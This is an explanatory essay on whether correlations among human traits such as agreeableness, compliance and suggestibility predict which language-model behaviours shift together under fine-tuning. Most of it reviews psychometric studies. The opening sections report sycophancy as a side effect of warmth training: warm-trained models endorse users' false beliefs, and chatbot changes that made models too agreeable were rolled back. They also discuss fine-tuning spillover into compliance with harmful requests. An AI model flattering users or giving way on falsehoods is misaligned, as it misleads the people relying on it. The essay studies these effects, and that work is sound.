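# Do human trait correlations predict which language model behaviours change together under fine-tuning?

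## The question and the terms it uses

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an already trained language model behaves. Companies use it to shape a chatbot's manner as well as its skills, and many now aim for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, Anthropic wants its models to keep a warm relationship with users, and Replika and Character.ai build theirs for friendship and romance.

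Suppose a company wants its health-advice chatbot to sound friendlier. It rewrites the chatbot's answers in a few thousand conversations and trains the model on the result. The tone changes as intended, but the company would also like to know what else will change, preferably before it pays for the training. The chatbot might now give way when a user insists on something false, flatter users more, or become easier to talk into giving dangerous help. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that some companies, including OpenAI, have already had to undo changes that made their chatbots too ready to agree.

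The question is whether correlations between human traits predict which behaviours of a language model change together under fine-tuning. If they do, they could help developers anticipate side effects, since nobody can test for every one. Human traits are correlated, and many people assume that warm, agreeable people are also easier to lead. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might show the same patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned that warm phrasing in human writing probably goes along with avoiding contradiction, so training a model to be warm may also make it less likely to contradict people. Much work on chatbot personas assumes the opposite, that a developer can change a model's style without changing its substance.

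### Traits and their correlations

A trait is a lasting behavioural tendency that varies from person to person. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires and then apply factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlations in terms of a few underlying dimensions. The best-known result is the Big Five. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* briefly defines four of them. Agreeableness is a desire for social harmony and getting along with others. Conscientiousness covers achievement, commitment to work and rule following. Extraversion is an interest in engaging with the world and in company, and neuroticism is a tendency towards negative feelings. The fifth trait, openness to experience, concerns curiosity and imagination.

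HEXACO, a rival to the Big Five, has six dimensions. It adds Honesty-Humility and defines agreeableness differently. The SAPA Project, an online personality survey, quotes HEXACO's creators as saying that Big Five agreeableness includes sympathy and sentimentality, whereas the HEXACO version centres on patience, gentleness and flexibility. The scale descriptions in Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* place sentimental attachment in a separate dimension, Emotionality.

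These boundaries affect the forecast for behaviours such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model might agree that London is the capital of France because the user suggested it. Lee and Ashton place something close to this under high Agreeableness, since people who score high on its Flexibility scale avoid arguments and accommodate even unreasonable suggestions. But Lee and Ashton place flattery for gain under low Honesty-Humility. Someone who treats sycophancy as conflict avoidance will expect a kinder model to be more sycophantic, while someone who treats it as manipulation has no reason to expect that, and may expect the reverse if the training also makes the model more honest.

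Warmth also differs slightly from agreeableness. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions, and a model could create that impression with a few habits of phrasing.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two traits vary together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which one trait falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together). The covariance structure is the full pattern of which traits rise and fall together, usually given as a table of correlations. A forecast from human psychology uses each correlation in the table to predict how much training a model towards one trait will shift the other.

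### Ways of changing a model

Researchers often refer to a model's propensities rather than its traits. A propensity is a measured tendency to behave in a certain way, and the term leaves open whether anything like a personality underlies that tendency.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. The model picks up whatever the examples have in common, including features nobody chose, such as their length or a habit of opening with praise.

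Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model on scores for its own answers, without example answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system grades each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the scorer rewards warmth, the model can learn a way of being warm that differs from the one in a set of human or machine-written examples.

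A persona prompt is an instruction to act as a certain kind of person, such as a trusting person who hates conflict. It doesn't change the model's weights, so trying one takes much less compute than either kind of training. Its effect ends when the instruction is removed.

Spillover is the change in one propensity when training or prompting targets another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, define it as a difference:

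S(A → B) = score on B after pushing the model towards A − score on B before

A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers convert the grades to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale, so a move from 95 to 99 counts for much more than a move from 50 to 54. They then average over many prompts and divide by a standard deviation so that changes in different propensities share a common unit. This standard deviation measures how widely scores vary among answers from one model and its altered versions, not among people. A shift of 0.3 on this scale is a different quantity from a human correlation of 0.3.

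### Correlation, joint change and cause

"Agreeableness goes with yielding" can mean that the two correlate across people, that they rise and fall together within one person over time, or that making someone more agreeable makes them yield more. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose that agreeableness (A) and readiness to yield (B) correlate at r = 0.3 across people, a number chosen only for illustration. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction is

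expected B = r × A

Someone one standard deviation above average on A should therefore be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on B. The prediction is loose, because the correlation accounts for r², or 9%, of the variance in B. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38% of people this agreeable will still yield less than the average person.

These correlations describe differences between people, so they don't show that raising one person's agreeableness by one standard deviation would change B by 0.3, or at all. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, explains why with an invented example in which people with a college degree at age 30 earn $1,500 a week at 40, and people without one earn $700. The degree may not account for all of the $800 difference, because intelligence may raise both education and income. Rohrer calls this structure, in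 which one cause has two effects, a fork. The two effects correlate even if neither influences the other.

The same can be done with agreeableness and yielding. Let fear of disapproval (F) be the common cause, with all three variables in standard deviations:

A = 0.55 × F + other influences on A

B = 0.55 × F + other influences on B

If the other influences are independent of F and of each other, A and B correlate at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3. Suppose a course in friendly manners raises someone's A by one standard deviation without changing F. B then stays the same. If A instead rises by one standard deviation because the person's fear of disapproval (F) has increased, B also rises by one standard deviation, more than three times what we would predict from the correlation. The same correlation is therefore compatible with no effect on B or a very large one, depending on what the intervention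 changes.

Change within a person can run opposite to the pattern across people. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer typos than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more typos when typing faster. In six sets of repeated measurements, they also found that averages for groups and for individuals agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that a survey at a single moment does not isolate differences between people, because its correlation depends on both the correlation between people's long-run averages and the correlation within persons.

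Fine-tuning is an intervention on one model, so its closest human parallel is the causal claim that changing one trait in a person changes others. The best human evidence would come from studies that change a trait in people and then measure the others. Most of the tables a forecaster could use report correlations across people instead. Applying them to fine-tuning requires the extra assumption that traits which correlate across people also change together within a person.

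One possibility is that training selects a character rather than altering one. Hunter and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which a language model learns a range of characters from its original training text and later training changes how much weight each one gets. If warmth training in effect replaces an average character with one who is a standard deviation warmer, it is like comparing two people who already differ, and 0.3 is a sensible forecast for B. If the training teaches only friendly phrasing, the course in manners is the better analogy, and the forecast should be close to zero.

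Fine-tuning is also a less precise intervention than the one in Rohrer's diagrams, where an arrow from A to B means that B would change if someone manipulated A directly and held the common causes constant. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their example answers never express a single trait in isolation, so they cannot fully separate what the model generalised from what the examples contained.

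### Three meanings of compliance

The literature uses one word for three things, and confusing them can make a forecast look right or wrong for no good reason.

In forensic psychology, trait compliance is a tendency to go along with others, to please them or avoid conflict, without necessarily believing them. The standard measure is the 20-item Gudjonsson Compliance Scale. Hang, Gudjonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale*, quote "I give in easily to people when I am pressured" as an example item. They distinguish this lasting trait from situational compliance, which is a response to one particular request. Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept what a questioner's leading questions or pressure imply, and psychologists test it with separate Gudjonsson scales. A suspect who signs a false confession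 to end an interview is compliant, while one who comes to believe the confession is suggestible. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, a study of children aged 10 to 15, attributes suggestibility mainly to beliefs and to losing track of where a memory came from, and compliance to a conscious decision to go along.

Compliance is also one of the six facets of Agreeableness in the NEO-PI-R, a Big Five questionnaire. *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness* lists it beside trust, straightforwardness, altruism, modesty and tender-mindedness. The facet describes how a person handles conflict, from deference to aggression. Someone who reports giving way in disputes will tend to score higher on both Agreeableness and the forensic measure of compliance, so part of any correlation between the two may come from asking similar questions twice.

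In AI safety, compliance usually means that a model carries out harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues measure this on a scale called "harm-refusal", where, despite the name, a high score means that the model gives usable help with harming, sabotaging or retaliating against someone. A model can give in to a user's false belief without being compliant in this sense. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues endorsed more false beliefs than the original models but refused harmful requests about as often. Below, "trait compliance" means the forensic trait, and "compliance with harmful requests" means the AI safety sense.

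### What a successful forecast would look like

A forecast can be right about the sign of a change, its size, or its rank among other changes. Hunter and colleagues rely mainly on rank, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the predicted changes with the order of the observed ones and ignores the distances between them. This is reasonable when the human and model scales have different units, but it can hide serious errors. If a forecaster predicts changes of +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2 in three propensities, and the observed changes are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every predicted sign is wrong. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will become more sycophantic needs the sign first, and then some idea of the size.

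The forecast also has to beat simpler ones that require no knowledge of human personality. Training often shifts a propensity in the same direction whichever trait it targets, which is called drift. If almost any fine-tuning makes a given model less careful about harmful requests, then warmth training will probably do so too, and predicting that result is little evidence for a psychological theory. To check for this, Hunter and colleagues average the effects of training towards all the other traits and use that average as a rival forecast. They also train models on neutral data that targets no particular trait, and they test whether the spillover in one model predicts the spillover in another.

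One correct prediction would also be weak evidence, because the study's 24 propensities form 552 ordered pairs and warmth followed by sycophancy is only one of them. Stronger support would be correct signs where human correlations are strong, little change where they are near zero, and a ranking that drift alone could not produce. Reversed signs among the pairs most strongly correlated in humans would be strong evidence against the forecast.

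For agreeableness and suggestibility, the pair of most interest, the scoring also depends on how the traits are related in people. Several studies find no correlation between agreeableness and suggestibility as measured by tests. If these studies are right, the human forecast is that training a model to be warmer will not change how easily leading questions sway it. A model that becomes easier to lead after this training is then evidence against the forecast, even if the result seems natural.

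## How agreeableness, suggestibility and compliance correlate in people

The strength of those null results as evidence depends on how psychologists measure the traits. They use self-report questionnaires for agreeableness and trait compliance, but measure suggestibility with an interview in which people accept or reject false details.

### The suggestibility interview

The standard interview is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (GSS), which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1984 to identify people likely to give false accounts under questioning. It has two versions with the same structure but different stories. In GSS 1, thieves attack a woman on holiday in Spain and take her handbag, and in GSS 2, a couple save a boy from a bicycle accident.

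The interviewer reads the story aloud or plays a recording, and the participant repeats everything they remember. After about 50 minutes of other tasks, the participant recalls the story again. The interviewer then asks 20 questions, five neutral and 15 leading. Ten of the leading questions invite agreement with a false detail, and five offer a choice between two wrong answers (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021, *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*). For example, the GSS 1 includes questions about whether the woman's glasses broke in the struggle and whether the assailants were tall or short. The interviewer then tells the participant that they made a number of errors, whether or not they made any, asks them to be more accurate, and repeats all 20 questions.

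Yield 1 is the number of leading questions the participant accepts in the first round, from 0 to 15. Yield 2 is the same count for the second round. Shift is the number of answers that change between the rounds, from 0 to 20 because it includes the neutral questions. Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift.

Suppose a participant accepts four leading questions in the first round. After the criticism she sticks to three of those answers, rejects the fourth suggestion, accepts three new ones and changes her answer to one neutral question. Her Yield 1 is 4, her Yield 2 is 6 and her Shift is 5. Only three of the five changes are new concessions, and one is a correction, which counts equally towards Shift. A high Shift score can therefore come from someone who gives in to the criticism or from someone who responds to it by thinking harder. The same problem arises when researchers count a language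 model's changed answers.

Some researchers add a free recall test one week later and count the false details from the leading questions that appear in the participant's account. This measure, which they call delayed suggestibility, separates people who went along with the interviewer at the time from people whose memory of the story has changed.

### Why people yield

Gudjonsson and Clark proposed the main theory of this behaviour in 1986. In their model, people accept a suggestion when they are uncertain of the answer, trust the interviewer and think they ought to be able to answer. Someone who can't remember whether the glasses broke, doesn't suspect a trick question and feels that a good witness would know may well answer yes. A suspicious person will look for the trick, and a person who remembers the story clearly can say that it never mentioned broken glasses. Even when all three conditions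 hold, people can say they don't know, as *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* points out.

The model predicts more suggestibility in people with poor memory, low intelligence, low self-esteem, a tendency to be anxious, little assertiveness or a fear of negative evaluation. Agreeableness is not on this list, but trust, one of the model's conditions for suggestibility, is a facet of agreeableness in the NEO questionnaires. That is some reason to expect a link but no reason to expect a strong one, because an agreeable person with a good memory has little uncertainty for the interviewer to exploit.

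Pires, Silva and Ferreira (2013), in *Portuguese adaptation of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales (GSS1 and GSS2)*, tested 87 adults and found that those who recalled more of the story accepted fewer leading questions (r = −0.45 for Yield 1). Recall correlated more weakly with Shift (r = −0.29). Participants aged 65 or over were more suggestible than younger ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took recall into account.

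Bain and Baxter (2000), in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, gave 56 people the GSS 1 with an interviewer who was either friendly or abrupt. Shift scores were higher when the interviewer was abrupt, so they partly reflect the interviewer's behaviour, not just the participant's personality.

### The compliance questionnaire

Gudjonsson published the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale (GCS) in 1989 as a companion to the interview. Respondents mark 20 statements true or false and get one point for each compliant answer, so scores run from 0 to 20. The compliant answer is "true" for 17 statements, such as "I try to please others" and "I tend to give in to people who insist that they are right". It is "false" for the other three, including one about strongly resisting pressure to do unwanted things.

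Some statements in the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale concern pleasing people and meeting expectations, while others concern discomfort with conflict or fear of authority figures. Drake and Egan (2015), in *Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale*, gave the scale to 691 staff and students at a British university. Gudjonsson's original grouping of the statements into three factors fitted their data poorly. Three factors worked best for men and four for women, and only one factor was similar in both sexes. Two people with the same total score may thus give in for different reasons, such as a wish for approval, which sounds closer to agreeableness, or fear, which sounds closer to neuroticism.

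In the original research, GCS scores were fairly stable when people took the questionnaire twice, one to three months apart (r = 0.88). But the answers depend on how well people know themselves, which may not be very well in this respect. In *Interrogative Suggestibility, Trait-Related and Morphofeatural Characteristics of Human Phenotype* (Nurmoja, 2005), Estonian students rated their own suggestibility, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with their interview scores, which was not statistically significant.

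### Agreeableness and tested suggestibility

Direct tests of the link between agreeableness and the GSS have mostly found no link. Pires and colleagues gave 51 Portuguese adults, mostly female students, both versions of the GSS and the 240-item NEO-PI-R. None of the five traits correlated significantly with Yield 1, Yield 2, Shift or total suggestibility on either version. Of these 40 correlations, about two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

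Nurmoja gave 61 Estonian students the GSS 2 and an 85-item Big Five questionnaire. Agreeableness had correlations of −0.05 with Yield 1, 0.06 with Yield 2, 0.01 with Shift and 0.00 with total suggestibility. The other four traits also had no significant correlations. The only significant personality results were for self-esteem. Students with lower self-esteem scored higher on Yield 2 (r = −0.32) and Shift (r = −0.29), as the Gudjonsson-Clark model predicts.

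Polczyk's 2005 study of the Polish GSS 1 also found no significant correlation with any Big Five trait. The American evidence is a little more mixed. According to Pires and colleagues, Liebman's team found no link between the GSS 2 and the five broad traits. But *Cognitive and psychosocial correlates of adults' eyewitness accuracy and suggestibility* (Liebman, McKinley-Pace and colleagues, 2002) reports that narrower facets of extraversion and conscientiousness predicted GSS 2 scores. Facets of agreeableness were associated with suggestibility only on a separate misinformation task, in which people receive false information about an event they have witnessed. Agreeableness may therefore matter for some kinds of suggestion and not for others, although testing many facets will usually produce a few associations by chance.

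*Personality Styles and Suggestibility*, which used a larger Portuguese sample of 258 adults, provides the best evidence for a positive link. Pires, Silva and Ferreira compared the GSS 1 with a questionnaire based on Theodore Millon's theory of personality. Its Cooperative/Agreeing scale, which describes friendly people who form strong attachments and tend to hide negative feelings, had a correlation of 0.13 with total suggestibility. This only just reaches significance, and the study tested 26 scales against four scores, so it could be due to chance. The Dutiful/Conforming scale, which describes formal, self-controlled people who respect authority, had a stronger correlation of 0.23. Oddly, the Submissive/Yielding scale had no significant correlation (0.09), and Shift had none with any of the 26 scales. If these results hold up, propriety and respect for authority predict yielding better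 than warmth does.

Nurmoja also tested what people believe about suggestibility. She photographed the 61 students and asked 101 others to judge from the pictures how suggestible each one was. Their judgements were almost unrelated to the interview scores (r = −0.06). But when a further group rated how serious 16 faces looked, the more serious ones tended to be those the judges had considered less suggestible (r = −0.66). Nurmoja chose these faces from the extremes, which inflates the correlation, but people still seem to hold a stereotype of the cheerful, easily led person, even though the data give it little support. Writers may repeat the stereotype, so a language model could learn it from text whether or not it is true.

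Suggestibility correlates weakly and inconsistently with neuroticism. Gudjonsson found a small but significant correlation in 1983, and Wolfradt and Meyer found one in 1998 in a partly psychiatric sample. Haraldsson, Polczyk, Nurmoja and Pires's team found none. Anxiety during the interview may matter more than an anxious disposition. In one of Gudjonsson's studies, Shift correlated at 0.42 with anxiety before the questions and at 0.69 with anxiety after the false criticism. Pires and colleagues measured anxiety only during the 50-minute wait and found a correlation with Shift of 0.06. Gudjonsson's higher figure may be partly because people who struggle with the questions have more reason to feel anxious afterwards.

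### Could the studies have missed a real link?

A null result from 51 people using a noisy test is weak evidence that no link exists. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the test's items, and a retest correlation estimates it from how similarly they score on two occasions. For both, a value of 1 means no random error.

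In the Portuguese GSS 1, alpha was 0.74 for Yield 1, 0.76 for Yield 2 and only 0.58 for Shift. The retest correlations were lower, at 0.39, 0.46 and 0.11 in the same order. They may understate the scale's reliability, because the false criticism works best the first time. A participant who suspects a trick at retest will respond differently even if their suggestibility hasn't changed.

Random error in either measure pulls an observed correlation towards zero. The standard formula for this attenuation is

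observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between agreeableness and Shift is 0.30. With a reliability of 0.58 for Shift and an assumed 0.85 for agreeableness, the expected correlation in the data is

0.30 × √(0.58 × 0.85) ≈ 0.21

With the retest figure of 0.11 in place of 0.58, it falls to about 0.09.

In a sample of 51, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.21, as expected, a study of that size would detect it only about 30% of the time. The Estonian study, with 61 people, would detect it a little under 40% of the time. Both studies would miss it more than 40% of the time, so two null results would be unsurprising even if the link is real. A study would need about 175 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

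Another weakness of the Estonian study is that its participants accepted very few suggestions. Their mean Yield 1 was 1.67, against 4.5 in a British sample, and the spread of scores was about half as wide. This seems more likely to weaken the results than to strengthen them, because a correlation is harder to see when nearly everyone scores close to zero. Nurmoja suggests instead that a group with little suggestibility adds rigour. If the students were like the British sample with the more suggestible people removed, a correlation of 0.30 would shrink to roughly 0.16 before allowing for unreliable measurement. Nurmoja also left out the 50-minute delay, and this probably made the story easier to remember and the questions easier to resist.

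Reliability seems to be low when scores are low. Hein and colleagues gave the GSS 1 online, without a live interviewer, to 560 German students. The mean Yield 1 was only 1.44 and its alpha was 0.43, lower than the alpha for Shift in the Portuguese version. A large sample doesn't fully compensate for a test that hardly distinguishes its participants. Volunteers in a study like this also have little to lose by giving a wrong answer, unlike police suspects or the subjects of staged obedience and false confession experiments.

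These problems make the null results inconclusive, but they are not evidence for a link. The Estonian estimate of 0.00 for total suggestibility has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.25, so it is consistent with a small correlation in either direction. The Cooperative/Agreeing result of 0.13 has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.25, and correcting it for unreliability, using typical reliabilities for the two instruments, raises it to around 0.17. The data are therefore compatible with no correlation or a small positive one, and give little support to a strong one.

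### Agreeableness and trait compliance

Few studies report a direct correlation between agreeableness and the GCS. Much of the research on compliance and personality used Eysenck's questionnaire, which measures extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism but not agreeableness. In 2004 Gudjonsson's group used it with Icelandic prisoners and students and found that more compliant people were more neurotic and less extraverted. They described the vulnerable type as the "unstable introvert".

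The main exception is the Chinese validation study by Hang and colleagues, which found a correlation of −0.097 between agreeableness and compliance in 8,632 students (95% confidence interval about −0.12 to −0.08). The more agreeable students described themselves as very slightly less compliant. Compliance correlated much more strongly with neuroticism (0.386), openness (−0.351), conscientiousness (−0.283) and extraversion (−0.251).

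This result counts against the popular assumption, but its measure of agreeableness was crude. The researchers used a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait, and one of the agreeableness items was the pair "sympathetic, warm". Random error from such a short scale cannot explain the negative sign, however, because it only shrinks a correlation. Even if the scale's reliability were as low as 0.40, the corrected correlation would be about −0.16.

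A more serious problem is that the short scale measures little of the deferential side of agreeableness. The full NEO-PI-R has a compliance facet that overlaps with the GCS, so it might show a positive correlation. For a company that wants a warmer chatbot, the short scale may be more relevant, because it comes closer to measuring warmth and doesn't define agreeableness as including giving way to others.

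The content of the GCS probably explains part of the pattern. Hang and colleagues split their version into three parts. Agreeableness correlated −0.100 with difficulty in coping with authority and conflict, −0.136 with social acceptance and 0.023 with eagerness to meet expectations. Agreeableness and eagerness were almost uncorrelated, even though the eagerness part includes avoiding confrontation and is where one would most expect a link. Compliance also correlated 0.405 with anxiety and −0.284 with self-esteem, which suggests that the scale mainly picks up people who give in because they feel weak or afraid.

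Another possible explanation is that people who want to make a good impression claim to be warm and deny that they give in. This would lower the correlation even if the traits had no real link. There is little evidence for this. In a study of 237 Icelandic prisoners, *The relationship of suggestibility and compliance with self-deception and other-deception* (2004) found no significant correlation between GCS scores and either self-deception or attempts to deceive others. Prisoners in Iceland may answer differently from students in Beijing, and Chinese schools and families value obedience more than many Western ones do, so one large sample from one country is a poor basis for a general claim about people.

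### Compliance and yielding under questioning

People who say they give in easily tend to give in during the interview. This is more impressive than a correlation between two questionnaires, because the GSS measures behaviour while the GCS relies on self-report. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to…* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) tested 229 Italian adults. The table compares its correlations between the GCS and the interview scores with those from Gudjonsson's original validation study and from *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, which tested 454 Italian schoolchildren.

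| Sample | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift | Total | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 119 adults | 0.40 | – | 0.53 | 0.55 | – |
| 229 Italian adults | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 454 Italian children, all ages | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Aged 10–12 (271) | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Aged 13–15 (183) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

All the correlations with immediate suggestibility are positive, but the score with the highest correlation varies between samples. In the original study, Shift had a higher correlation than Yield 1, which fits the idea that compliance is a response to pressure. The highest correlation was for Yield 2 in the 2026 study and for Yield 1 in the children. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop in the Shift correlation from 0.53 to 0.17 between the two adult samples.

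The Yield 2 figure for the youngest children looks unreliable. Their mean score was 8.99 and the standard deviation was 7.24, on a scale from 0 to 15. With that mean, the standard deviation could be at most about 7.35, and only if every child scored either 0 or 15, so a data error seems more likely. In the older group, where the standard deviation was a plausible 3.77, the correlation was 0.35, almost exactly the same as in the Italian adults.

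It makes sense that compliance correlates with Yield 2, which counts the suggestions that people accept after the interviewer has criticised them. Shift comes from the same two rounds of answers but also counts corrections, which may be why compliance predicts it less well. Correcting the adult correlation of 0.35 for unreliability raises it to about 0.46, if the reliability is about 0.82 for Yield 2, as in the Italian children, and 0.72 for the GCS. The correlation may be inflated, though, because the adults filled in the GCS after the interview, and someone who has just backed down in front of a stranger may be readier to agree that they give in easily.

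Compliant people were also less likely to contradict the interviewer with a reason, for example by saying that the story contained no such detail. The number of these explanations in the first round correlated with GCS scores at −0.18 in the adults and −0.33 in the children. Plain "no" answers were almost unrelated to compliance in the adults (0.03), but more compliant children tended to give fewer of them (−0.22).

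The near-zero result for delayed suggestibility suggests that much of this yielding doesn't change what people remember. In the 2026 study, adults who described themselves as compliant accepted more false details during the interview, but a week later their own accounts contained no more of them than other people's did. Distrust of one's own memory, measured by a questionnaire about remembering things that never happened, did predict delayed suggestibility (r = 0.33). It also predicted Yield 1 (0.34) but was barely related to compliance (0.11). People can therefore accept the same leading question because they doubt their memory or because they want to avoid a dispute, and Yield 1 does not distinguish these reasons.

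Compliance and suggestibility are not completely separate. When Gudjonsson and colleagues also accounted for memory and styles of refusal, compliance did help predict delayed suggestibility. The children's correlation of 0.12 was also statistically significant, though small.

### How far the three-way assumption holds

The popular assumption treats agreeableness, compliance and suggestibility as a single cluster. Only the link between compliance and immediate suggestibility has good support. It might seem that the rest should follow, because agreeable people surely comply more and compliant people yield more. But correlations don't carry over in this way. If compliance were the only connection between agreeableness and Yield 2, the expected correlation between those two would be the product of the two links. With the Chinese figure for agreeableness and the Italian figure for Yield 2, that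 gives

−0.097 × 0.353 ≈ −0.03

Even if the true link between agreeableness and compliance were a generous 0.50, the product would be only about 0.18.

The human correlations therefore suggest that training a model to be warmer would barely change how much it yields, and that any increase is more likely to be small than large. Low self-esteem, fear of conflict and respect for authority are probably better predictors than warmth of who gives way.

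## What happens when people are pressed to yield or trained to change

Volunteers in most suggestibility studies had little reason to care whether they accepted a false detail about a stolen handbag. Other experiments put people under more pressure, and in one of them agreeable people did give in more.

### Obedience on a fake game show

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Many volunteers continued to the maximum. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) followed up people who had taken part in a television version of the experiment.

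The participants, 76 adults from the Paris area, thought they were filming the pilot of a game show. A rigged draw always made the participant the questioner and the researchers' accomplice the contestant. For each wrong answer, the questioner had to give the contestant a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460. The contestant got 24 of the 27 questions wrong. The questioner heard recorded grunts from 80 volts, then screams and pleas to stop, and nothing after 420 volts. If the questioner hesitated, the host could use five prods, ending with "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?"

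In the standard version, 81% of participants obeyed to the end. When the host left the stage early, 28% did, but only seven people took part in that version.

Eight months later, 35 men and 31 women from the versions with a host present answered a seemingly unrelated phone survey that included a 40-adjective Big Five questionnaire. The strongest shock each person gave had a rank correlation of 0.26 with agreeableness (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.47) and 0.34 with conscientiousness (0.11 to 0.54). Its correlations with the other three traits were close to zero, including 0.08 for neuroticism.

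The outcome was behaviour, so this result can't come from overlap between two sets of questions. It is a little surprising, because an agreeable questioner had reason to sympathise with the screaming contestant as well as to please the host. The last prod may have eased that conflict by presenting the next shock as a favour to the contestant, who was on the questioner's team.

But 66 people is a small sample, and the interval for agreeableness almost reaches zero. Obeying may also have changed how participants later described themselves, although Bègue and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely after eight months. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, in which people could obey, refuse or report an unethical request. No personality measure distinguished those who obeyed from those who refused.

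### Pressure from groups and other witnesses

Agreeableness seems to matter less when the pressure comes from equals. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after others in the group have deliberately given a wrong answer. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when the researchers paid for correct ones. When asked for political opinions instead, they conformed 38% of the time. Openness was the only Big Five trait with a convincing link to conformity.

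Studies of eyewitness memory give mixed results. *Personality and Memory Conformity* describes an experiment in which 99 people watched a crime film and then discussed it with another witness, who mentioned six true details and six false ones. Each participant later filled in a recall questionnaire alone. More agreeable participants reported more of the true details. Reporting the false details was associated with low openness, low extraversion and low neuroticism, but not with agreeableness.

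If agreeable people repeated whatever their partner said, they should have picked up both kinds of detail. Perhaps they listened more closely and dropped what clashed with their own memory. They also had nobody to please while they filled in the questionnaire. The result could be due to chance, though, because the study tested five traits against several outcomes and measured those traits with a ten-item questionnaire.

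*The relationship between the big 5 personality traits* reports a similar experiment in which 80 people received misinformation about a filmed robbery. Of the five traits, only openness was related to how well they recognised what had happened. *Cognitive and psychosocial correlates of adults' eyewitness accuracy and suggestibility* did link facets of agreeableness to accepting misinformation, so whether agreeableness matters may depend on the task or on which facets a questionnaire covers.

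### False confessions in the laboratory

In 1996 Kassin and Kiechel asked students to type letters on a computer without touching the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. None of them had, but 69% signed a confession. Everyone signed when the typing was fast and a second person claimed to have seen them press the key. Horselenberg's team later threatened participants with losing 80% of their payment and got similar results.

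*The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) pooled computer-crash experiments that also measured suggestibility or trait compliance. People who signed a false confession scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than people who refused (Cohen's d = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.55). If the groups are equal in size, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. The difference in compliance was smaller and not significant (d = 0.12, −0.18 to 0.43).

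Otgaar and colleagues conclude that suggestibility is a more important risk factor than compliance, but the individual results they list don't clearly support this. The two largest studies of compliance found effects of 0.48 (196 students) and 0.11 (219 students). Weighted by sample size, the listed effects average about 0.29 for suggestibility and 0.28 for compliance, assuming the two halves of one split experiment were equally large.

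Some participants came to believe that they had pressed the key. Neither suggestibility (d = 0.00) nor compliance (d = 0.09) predicted this belief, though the evidence comes from only two or three small datasets.

Among real suspects and prisoners the differences are much larger, at 1.09 for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance. Several of these studies compared alleged false confessors with suspects who had resisted interrogation, which exaggerates the difference by leaving out the people in between. In the largest comparison, of Icelandic prisoners, the difference was 0.33 for compliance and zero for suggestibility. Researchers also can't be sure the confessions were false.

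None of these comparisons included agreeableness. Any influence it had on signing through compliance would be small. Even if agreeableness and compliance correlated at 0.5, the reweighted effect of 0.28 would imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between agreeableness and signing.

### Why obedience and suggestibility might differ

The difference between the correlation of 0.26 in the game show and Nurmoja's 0.00 in the suggestibility interview may be due to chance. If the true correlations were equal, samples of 66 and 61 people would give correlations at least this far apart about one time in seven.

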